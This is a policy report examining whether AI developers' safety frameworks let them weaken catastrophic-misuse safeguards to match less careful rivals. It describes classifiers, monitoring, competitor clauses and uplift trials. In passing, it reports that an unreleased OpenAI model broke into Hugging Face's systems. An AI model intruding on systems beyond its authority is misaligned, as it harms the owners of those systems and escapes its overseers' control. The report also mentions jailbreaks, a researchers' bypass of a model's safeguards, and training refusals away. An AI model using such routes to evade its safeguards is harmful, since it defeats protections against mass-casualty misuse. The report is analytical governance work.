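# Whether Safeguards Against Catastrophic Misuse Can Be Relaxed to Match Less Careful Rivals

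## What the safeguards do and when the question arises

Deployment safeguards are the protections that AI developers put on a model in use to prevent people from using it to cause harm. The strictest, on models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, guard against catastrophic misuse, meaning deliberate use of a model to cause mass harm with a biological or chemical weapon or a major cyberattack. Several developers have published safety rules under which they may lower some of these protections if a rival releases a comparable model without them. They reason that the danger then exists whatever they do, so their own caution would do little to reduce it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warns that such rules could let the least responsible company set the standard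 for the rest.

The safeguards are disputed mainly because they don't stop only criminals. Much of the knowledge at stake is dual use, meaning it serves both good and bad purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines also have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, so a system that has only the text will refuse some honest people, help some dishonest ones, or both.

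### How a request passes through a safeguarded model

The first layer is in the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests before they release it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, people (or another AI system working from written principles) judge the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This training changes how the model responds to requests but leaves its knowledge largely intact. A user can therefore sometimes get the knowledge out by rewording the request, which is called a jailbreak, and someone able to train the model further can undo the refusals with as few as several dozen harmful examples. Developers can also try to keep dangerous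 knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data, though much of the same material makes a model useful to doctors and security teams.

Developers add classifiers around the model, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that only judge whether a text falls in a forbidden area. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from what it calls a constitution, a written set of rules about which content to allow or block.

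Checking the question and the answer separately can miss harm, because an answer that looks innocent alone may be plainly harmful next to the question that prompted it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange" classifier. It checks the request, then checks the answer together with the request, a batch of words at a time. This takes more computing, so they put a smaller classifier in front to screen everything and pass whatever looks suspicious to the larger one. In one version, it passed on about a tenth of the traffic. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because an alarm only sends the exchange to the larger classifier and doesn't refuse the request. In the final version, the first screen is a linear probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of numbers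 the model has already computed internally while writing and turns it into a probability of harm.

The developer chooses what happens when a classifier flags an exchange. The Frontier Model Forum lists blocking or altering the answer, ending the session, sending the exchange to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting the police. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable Claude model answers instead. The developer also chooses how cautious the classifiers are. Anthropic deliberately has them block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. At Fable 5's launch, that margin was so wide that the classifiers caught almost every question about biology.

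Account monitoring is meant to catch misuse spread over many conversations, which a classifier that looks at one conversation can miss. Anthropic requires that it can keep all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability for 30 days, partly to spot attacks that run across many requests. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's Jared Kaplan said that people who consistently try to jailbreak Claude lose their access. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* covers a case from September 2026 in which Anthropic cut off researchers who had concealed where they were and what they were working on. Anthropic acted on a pattern of use because a single biology request can look legitimate. Monitoring can also affect what a model refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that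 GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk.

Some users go the other way and get looser treatment. Under trusted access, a developer checks who a user is and what the work is for, then lifts some of the safeguards. Fable 5 has a twin, Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with safeguards removed in some areas, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By October 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers for its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

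| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations, and individuals who prove their identity |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a system to test it, and writing the tools for them | Organisations only, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | The same kind of testing on power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Organisations only, up to 25 users, reviewed together with the US government |

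In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI has a comparable scheme for selected research institutions, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. In describing it, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

### Theft and open-weight models

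All of these layers depend on the user reaching the model through servers that the developer or a partner company controls. Someone who steals the model's weights, the long list of numbers that make it up, gets a copy without classifiers or monitoring and can train away the refusals. Developers guard against theft with different tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company encrypts the saved copies of Astra and restricts which staff and systems can reach them. Anthropic's safety rules of October 2024 had a Security Standard for protection against theft and a separate Deployment Standard for safeguards against misuse. The dispute about rivals is mostly about deployment safeguards, which a developer could lower while guarding its weights as closely as before.

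The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer cannot see what people do with their copies, stop them from training the safeguards away, or take the copies back. It therefore matters to a cautious developer whether a rival's weakly guarded model is open-weight. A company that runs such a model on its own servers can add a classifier later, but it loses that option once it publishes the weights.

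### Thresholds, uplift and baselines

Developers use safety frameworks to tie the strength of their safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to cross this threshold.

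The thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated alternative. Anthropic uses the word for help that a malicious person could not have got elsewhere, such as from a search engine. The size of the uplift depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 novices in 100 would succeed at some dangerous task with a search engine and 5 in 100 with a new model. The model's uplift over the search engine is 3 in 100. If 5 in 100 would also succeed with a rival's existing model, the new model's uplift over the rival's is zero.

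Risk divides in the same way. Absolute risk is the total risk of harm, whatever its source. Marginal risk is the part that one model or one decision adds to a baseline:

marginal risk = risk after the decision − risk at the baseline

In another invented example, the absolute risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per year with the tools of 2021. It rises to 10 in 1,000 when a company releases an unguarded model, and to 11 in 1,000 when a second company drops its own safeguards in response. The second company has added 1 in 1,000 to the risk that existed after the first company's release, and the two companies together have added 10 in 1,000 to the 2021 risk.

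Williams and colleagues list several baselines that people use for marginal risk: human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because absolute risk is hard to estimate for rare events that depend on circumstances. They worry about using a competitor's model as the baseline. A competitor clause is a provision that makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

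A safeguard is relaxable if such a clause lets the developer lower it, and fixed if the developer keeps it regardless. For example, a developer's cyber classifier is relaxable if the developer will narrow it once a rival's model helps with the same break-ins. The same developer's block on help with pandemic pathogens is fixed if it will stay in place no matter what anyone else releases.

Developers also loosen safeguards for reasons unrelated to rivals. One is to correct errors. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, and the new version was better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, so about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Another is trusted access, which depends on a judgement about a particular user. The question about rivals arises only when a developer still thinks a safeguard blocks what it should, but considers lowering it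 because a rival's model allows the same thing.

### Where the reasoning came from

The comparison with other models comes from a debate about open weights. In 2023 the US government ordered a report on the benefits and risks of models whose weights are widely available, while researchers disagreed sharply about whether releases like Meta's Llama 2 were dangerous. In a Stanford policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued that the critical question was how much risk open models add to what closed models or existing technology already pose.

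Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a procedure two months later. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, establishes how much of that risk exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these six steps and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. When they tried the procedure themselves, they judged the added risk of open models low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. On biology, they cited two studies from the time in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information an attacker would need.

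Those findings describe the models of 2023 and early 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic assessed that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to a malicious actor in biology. The paper's method still applies, as does its caution that the method is not a complete way to decide on a release, because it cannot weigh added benefits against added risk.

Developers have since applied the same kind of comparison to their own safeguards, using a rival's model as the baseline. The comparison also comes up after a safeguard fails. In mid-2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic pointed out that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, according to the news site DIGIT. Anthropic was using the comparison to assess a failure, whereas a competitor clause uses it to decide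 what a safeguard should be.

### The argument for relaxing

The case for lowering a safeguard has four premises, and a developer can test each at a later step of the decision.

1. A rival's model gives a malicious user the same help with the same harmful task. Testing this means measuring what the rival's model can do, which is part of checking the rival's model and its safeguards.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker, so the user really can get that help. The same check covers this, with attention to protections that an outsider may not be able to see.
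3. A malicious user whom the careful developer turns away can go to the rival instead. This is a claim about how attackers behave, and it belongs to the estimate of how far total risk would rise.
4. The careful developer's safeguards therefore prevent little harm, while they go on costing money and withholding useful answers from honest people. The first half follows from the other premises if they hold, and the same estimate of total risk puts a figure on it. The second half depends on what relaxing would gain and lose commercially.

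The developer then concludes that it may lower the safeguard. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable, though they go on to question it, since a company may well ask why it should spend time and money on measures that do not make the world appreciably safer. The premises can hold in one area but not another. A rival's model may match the developer's at breaking into computers but be far behind it in virology, in which case the argument supports lowering the cyber safeguards but not the biological ones.

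Even if every premise is true, a board would still need to know what happens when every developer reasons this way, whether the law allows the change, and which safeguards it wants to keep fixed. Before that, it has to read what the company has already promised in its published rules.

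## What developers' published rules allow

By October 2025, twelve companies and the Shanghai AI Lab had each published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these thirteen frameworks refer, openly or by implication, to the risk a developer's model adds to that from competitors' models. The six belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI has an explicit clause with conditions. Anthropic had a looser one until February 2026, when it replaced the clause with something harder to classify. The other four mostly put the comparison in their definitions, where it is easy to miss.

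The companies write these rules themselves and can rewrite them, so the date on a version matters as much as the wording.

### OpenAI's five conditions

The clause is in a short section titled "Marginal risk" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework. The first version, from 2023, had no similar clause. The framework rates a capability as High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and as Critical if it opens a new kind of route. If another leading developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only in the area where the rival has the dangerous capability. A rival's weak cyber safeguards, for example, would not justify loosening OpenAI's biological ones.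 The clause does not require OpenAI to loosen any safeguards.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has the capability and lacks the safeguards. The framework does not define rigour or require anyone outside the company to check the finding. It also applies when a rival has only developed a model, since its wording is "develop or release". That is broader than the reasoning behind it supports, because an unreleased model is no help to a malicious customer whom OpenAI turns away. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the framework, mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system, which fits the argument better.

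The next condition is that lowering the safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This is demanding in one respect, because it covers the total risk and not only OpenAI's share. But OpenAI counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI could therefore still meet the condition if the change led to many attacks that each fell below that threshold. The framework also puts no number on "meaningfully". In the previous section's invented example, the second company raised the yearly risk of catastrophe from 10 to 11 in 1,000. That increase is a tenth of the existing risk, but it is also as much risk as the whole world faced in 2021, and OpenAI's wording doesn't settle which comparison counts.

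OpenAI must also acknowledge publicly that it is making the adjustment. The clause doesn't specify when, so the acknowledgement could come before or after the change. OpenAI also doesn't have to list which protections it has lowered.

The condition that sounds most reassuring is that OpenAI will keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI gives the reason too, which is to avoid a race to the bottom. Taken alone, the condition is very weak. Suppose that the rival's safeguards block 20% of harmful attempts and OpenAI's block 95%:

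| | Share blocked | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival | 20% | 800 |
| OpenAI before the change | 95% | 50 |
| OpenAI after the change | 21% | 790 |

At a 21% block rate, OpenAI is still more protective than the rival and so meets the condition, although nearly sixteen times as many harmful attempts now succeed on its model as before. The clause sets no minimum level of protection and no minimum margin over the rival. If the rival later dropped to 10%, OpenAI could meet the condition at 11%. If the rival were an open-weight model whose users had trained away its refusals, almost any working block would meet it. OpenAI also leaves open how to measure protection. A developer might block a larger share of attempts than its rival but cover fewer topics, or have stricter classifiers but looser account checks.

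The condition on overall risk would stop OpenAI from going to 21%. The extra 740 successes are acceptable only if nearly all of those users would have got the same help from the rival anyway, which depends on how attackers behave.

Finally, OpenAI must "share information to validate this claim", meaning the claim that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. Read literally, the clause requires OpenAI to share evidence for the weakest condition but lets it withhold the most important assessment, that overall risk has not meaningfully risen. The clause also doesn't specify who should receive the information. OpenAI's announcement of the framework lists the other four conditions but omits this one.

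### Who decides at OpenAI, and a second route

OpenAI has no special procedure for using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Leadership can therefore lower a safeguard under the clause without a vote of the full board.

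A rival's model can also affect the decision earlier, when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, the group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies guard them. The five conditions do not apply at this step, and public evidence is enough without rigorous confirmation.

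Suppose that OpenAI is preparing a new model and a rival has already released an equally capable one with weak protections. The group could conclude that moderate safeguards are sufficient given the baseline. Because the new model never had stricter safeguards, OpenAI would not have lowered any, and it might see no adjustment to acknowledge. OpenAI doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together. A careful reading would apply the five conditions whenever a rival's model is the reason weaker safeguards are judged sufficient, but the framework doesn't require that reading.

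The clause may also cover more than deployment safeguards. In the next section of the framework, OpenAI uses the phrase "safeguards (safety and security controls)", which suggests that the word can include protections against theft of the model's weights. A board that wanted to keep those protections whatever rivals did would need to put that in writing separately.

OpenAI's 2025 framework set no safeguard standard for Critical capability, so there was none to lower. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. That changed in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and set out the safeguards the model needed.

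### The rewrite and the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was changing the framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way and that most of the document dated back to 2023. The additions OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security while a model is still in training. OpenAI did not indicate whether it would keep the clause about rivals.

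The new version does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI rated Astra under the Preparedness Framework on September 1 and linked to the April 2025 announcement. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a longer account of its practices that follows a model from research to release. The April 2025 clause therefore still appears to be in force, but a board relying on it should expect the text to change.

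In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which a reader could mistake for the rewrite. It explains how the company's practices meet new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the newer document did not replace the older one.

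It is less clear whether the Frontier Governance Framework has its own competitor clause. Its chapter on assessing and reducing risk has no heading about competitors or marginal risk, but such a clause could be under "Systemic risk acceptance determination" or "Safety mitigations". An auditor should check whether those two parts require a fixed level of protection. If they do, OpenAI could meet all five conditions of the older clause and still break the rules it wrote for regulators.

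### Anthropic from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, had a narrow exception under which the company might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that it was "likely to lead to imminent global catastrophe if not stopped". AI also had to be useful in stopping that actor, and Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. The purpose of loosening the restrictions would have been to defend against that actor, whereas the argument about rivals in the previous section is that safeguards have become pointless.

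The pointlessness argument appeared in Anthropic's policy from version 2.0 (October 2024) through version 2.2 (May 2025). Under this text, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was on track to do so imminently, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

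OpenAI's clause of April 2025 is stricter than Anthropic's on most points. OpenAI has to confirm that the rival already has the capability, while Anthropic could act on a forecast. OpenAI also has to assess the effect on overall risk in each case, whereas Anthropic stated in advance that its own contribution would be small. Only OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic did, however, promise to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI made no comparable promise on regulation, and it has to acknowledge publicly only that it has adjusted its safeguards, not how dangerous the situation has become.

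### Anthropic's rules in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, then made four smaller revisions. The newest version listed on a page Anthropic updated on December 2 was 3.4, in effect since July 8. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the sentence about lowering required safeguards. The company instead divides its rules into what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

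Anthropic explains this as a response to a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on several developers and none can control it alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful would lose their ability to do safety research. It describes its earlier policy as a commitment to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description isn't quite accurate, since the 2024 and 2025 versions had an exception for cases where other developers did not. The policy has still changed, because rivals used to matter only in that exception and now affect how the whole document is arranged.

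Anthropic's published rules include a table with one row for each dangerous capability. One column lists the company's own plans, "those which we expect to achieve regardless of what any other company does". The next lists its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic lists its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons in the column for its own plans. For models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known type of weapon, it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, trusted access, and continuing tests for jailbreaks. The details may change, but Anthropic says the measures will remain at least as robust. These are fixed safeguards in the terms used here, so if a rival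 released an unguarded model with the same biological knowledge, Anthropic would have no reason under its own rules to drop its classifiers.

The commitment is somewhat flexible. Its only explicit benchmark is the first generation of classifiers, which leaves room to argue about how far Anthropic could relax a stricter later system. The flexibility also depends on what "robust" covers. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier of August 2026 let through many more harmless requests, which is compatible with the commitment if getting a harmful request past the classifier is just as hard as before.

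For weapons of a new type, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for known weapons, and to a wider range of uses. The matching industry recommendation is much stricter. Under it, even a well-funded team should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably, and security against theft would have to rise to a level meant to withstand very capable attackers. Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation for known weapons continuously, though it does not guarantee this, and it makes no similar statement about new ones. The present protections are therefore fixed, but the stronger ones that Anthropic thinks a more dangerous model would need may depend on what other developers do.

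The table covers known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development, but not cyber misuse. Anthropic's cyber classifiers and tiers of vetted access come from other policies. Version 3.4 neither expressly permits Anthropic to lower its cyber safeguards because of a rival nor commits it to keeping them. This is probably the most important gap for this report, because cyber is the area where Anthropic has already pointed to what rivals' models can do, after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards.

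### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Version 3.4 has a procedure for arguments about rivals. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, the report has to cover four more things:

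- how Anthropic's models and protections compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or making them more capable
- what it did to warn the public and press for regulation

The last item continues the 2024 promise to make the case for regulation, but now Anthropic must account for it in writing. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk already posed by other companies' models.

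The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that can appoint directors. When marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule, which lets management use the clause on its own authority under a board committee's oversight.

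These rules also have weak points. Anthropic must cover the four extra topics when it justifies its decision "partly" on marginal risk, but it needs the two approvals only when that argument plays a major role, and the policy doesn't specify who decides whether it does. The approval also applies to the Risk Report, not to the change itself. If Anthropic lowered a safeguard a week after publishing one report, the next might be nearly six months away. That next report would have to discuss the change, if it was noteworthy, and its effect on overall risk, but perhaps only after the change had been made. In the meantime, Anthropic must make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes to the protections it has described do not significantly increase risk.

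### Commitments that only raise standards

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. All three commitments favour stronger safeguards. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay its work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying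 a release. This last commitment isn't limited to highly capable models.

None of this permits Anthropic to lower a safeguard, but careless rivals can release it from the higher duties. The first commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second applies only if there is strong evidence that *all* competitors with a highly capable model have contained the risk. If three of four such competitors can show this and the fourth cannot, Anthropic has no duty under this commitment to match the three. It would still have to follow its own plans, including the chemical and biological protections, but only the milder commitment about affordable improvements would require more of it under the appendix.

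These commitments became more pressing in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on the models it expects rather than those it has. In an assessment dated a day earlier, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold. The commitment for a developer in the lead covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could apply before a highly capable model exists. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close, which would be hard to find while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength.

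In the first of the smaller revisions, in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may pause development or deployment even when none of the situations in the appendix has arisen, so their absence does not justify going ahead.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Other developers' rules take rivals into account at different points. The table shows these rules as Williams and colleagues recorded them in October 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so it is worth checking for later versions before making a decision.

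| Developer | What another company's model can change | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The recommended level of security against theft | It may adjust the level if its model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta (February 2025) | Whether a model reaches the critical threshold | It does so only if the threat "would not occur without this particular model" |
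| Microsoft (February 2025) | The capability level Microsoft assigns to a model | It considers uplift beyond existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models" |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Whether a model crosses the thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks | It looks for material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools" |
| xAI | Nothing identified | It has a framework, but Williams and colleagues do not list it among the six |

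xAI's absence from the six is only weak evidence that it has no such provision, since Williams and colleagues write "at least six".

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, did not mention rivals. In February 2025 the company added a line saying that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, which could have covered almost any safeguard. It removed that line in September 2025. The framework still says that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, but its explicit permission concerns security levels. The general reasoning could also apply to refusals and classifiers, but the framework does not explicitly permit weakening them.

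Meta's definition has the strongest effect. Suppose Meta and another company both have models that could help someone carry out the same attack. Because the attacker could use the other company's model instead, Meta's model is not essential and does not meet the critical threshold. If the other company applied the same definition, its model would not meet the threshold either, even though both models could be dangerous. Meta may not apply the definition so literally, and Williams and colleagues find it unclear how the company applies it in practice.

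Microsoft's and Amazon's rules are vaguer. Microsoft mentions open-weight models, which fits the argument for relaxing fairly well, because nobody can recall those models once they are released. But it treats them as only one consideration in a wider assessment. Amazon's example of an existing tool is internet search. Another company's chatbot could also count, though Amazon doesn't say so.

Putting the comparison with rivals into the threshold changes what a company has to disclose. At OpenAI, a rival's release cannot bring a model back below the biological threshold, because OpenAI measures it against the tools available in 2021. The model still counts as dangerous, and OpenAI has to use its clause to lower the safeguards. Under a definition like Meta's, the model may never count as critical, in which case the company has no required safeguards to lower and nothing to announce.

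### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer appears to have announced using one of these provisions, though the evidence is indirect. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge doing so, and its announcements about Astra in August and September 2026 describe tighter controls. It held back its largest planned training run of that kind, isolated research on the model more strictly, and required stronger safeguards for release.

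In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy described the situation in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, and said that this "has not yet arisen". If Anthropic relied on marginal risk to justify its models in the following weeks, its rules required it to explain the argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, so an auditor should look there first. At the end of November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

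The lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used its explicit clause, which requires one. It is much weaker evidence about the Safety Advisory Group's review of baseline risk, or about the thresholds at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Under those provisions, a company could already have given a model lighter safeguards because a rival's model offered the same help, without having to tell anyone that this was the reason.

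## Checking the rival's model and its safeguards

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has dangerous capability and lacks comparable safeguards, which are also the first two premises of the argument for relaxing. A developer can test both to some extent by opening an account with the rival, or by downloading the model if the weights are open. However, most published comparisons measure a model's average capability, while the argument for relaxing depends on the narrower question of whether a malicious user could get the same help with the same harmful task.

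### How testers measure uplift

The easiest method is to put a fixed set of questions to a model and mark its answers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses one set for biology and another for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, and models overtook them in biology in early 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a wider range of tests that OpenAI used for GPT-5, including written questions on each stage of creating a biological threat and several sets on working out why an experiment has failed. In cybersecurity, testers use puzzles in which the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program, and "cyber ranges",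 simulated networks that the model has to attack step by step.

Question sets are the easiest way for a developer to compare its own model with a rival's, because it can run the same questions on both in one afternoon. They measure a model's knowledge, but a novice may not be able to get all of that knowledge out of the model.

In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or professional hackers try to get dangerous help from a model, then judge how useful it was. They can follow up on an answer and change their approach, so they find abilities that a fixed set of questions misses. But the result depends on who they are and how long they spend. If a developer's experts spent weeks on its own model and two days on a rival's, any difference in the results would mostly reflect the difference in effort.

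A randomized trial comes closest to the definition of uplift, because it compares people who have the model with people who have only the alternative. UK AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol, meaning step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet. Odds are different from chances, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 54% of the AI group would have. The participants did not have to carry out the protocol.

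### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the practical part. In summer 2025 they brought 153 people with little or no lab experience to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. They set goals but gave no instructions, and judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

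The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached almost every intermediate step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility that AI made success less likely.

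This is weak evidence that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues designed the study expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes in either group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is better evidence against a very large effect, since the range makes it unlikely that those models improved novices' performance on an average task more than 2.6-fold.

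The trial also suggests why question sets overstate how much models help in practice. Experts write most of the questions, in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

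Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most capable models could do. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to be public. Anthropic's August 2026 assessment that Fable 5 could give significant uplift in biology suggests that the result may now be different.

Even a newer trial of the same design would not show whether a rival's model gives the same help as the developer's own, because the design compares AI with the internet, not one company's AI with another's. A direct comparison would need very large groups. If 5% of novices succeeded with the rival's model and 10% with the developer's, the standard formula gives about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. In practice, a developer will have to compare the two models with question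 sets and red-teaming and infer the difference in uplift.

Developers find it hard to confirm dangerous capabilities even in their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company couldn't rule it out. Anthropic knew how it had trained the model and could run it without safeguards, which a competitor can't do with a closed model. Anthropic added protections because it was uncertain, but under OpenAI's clause a developer can't remove protections because it suspects a rival's model might be as capable. It has to confirm that first.

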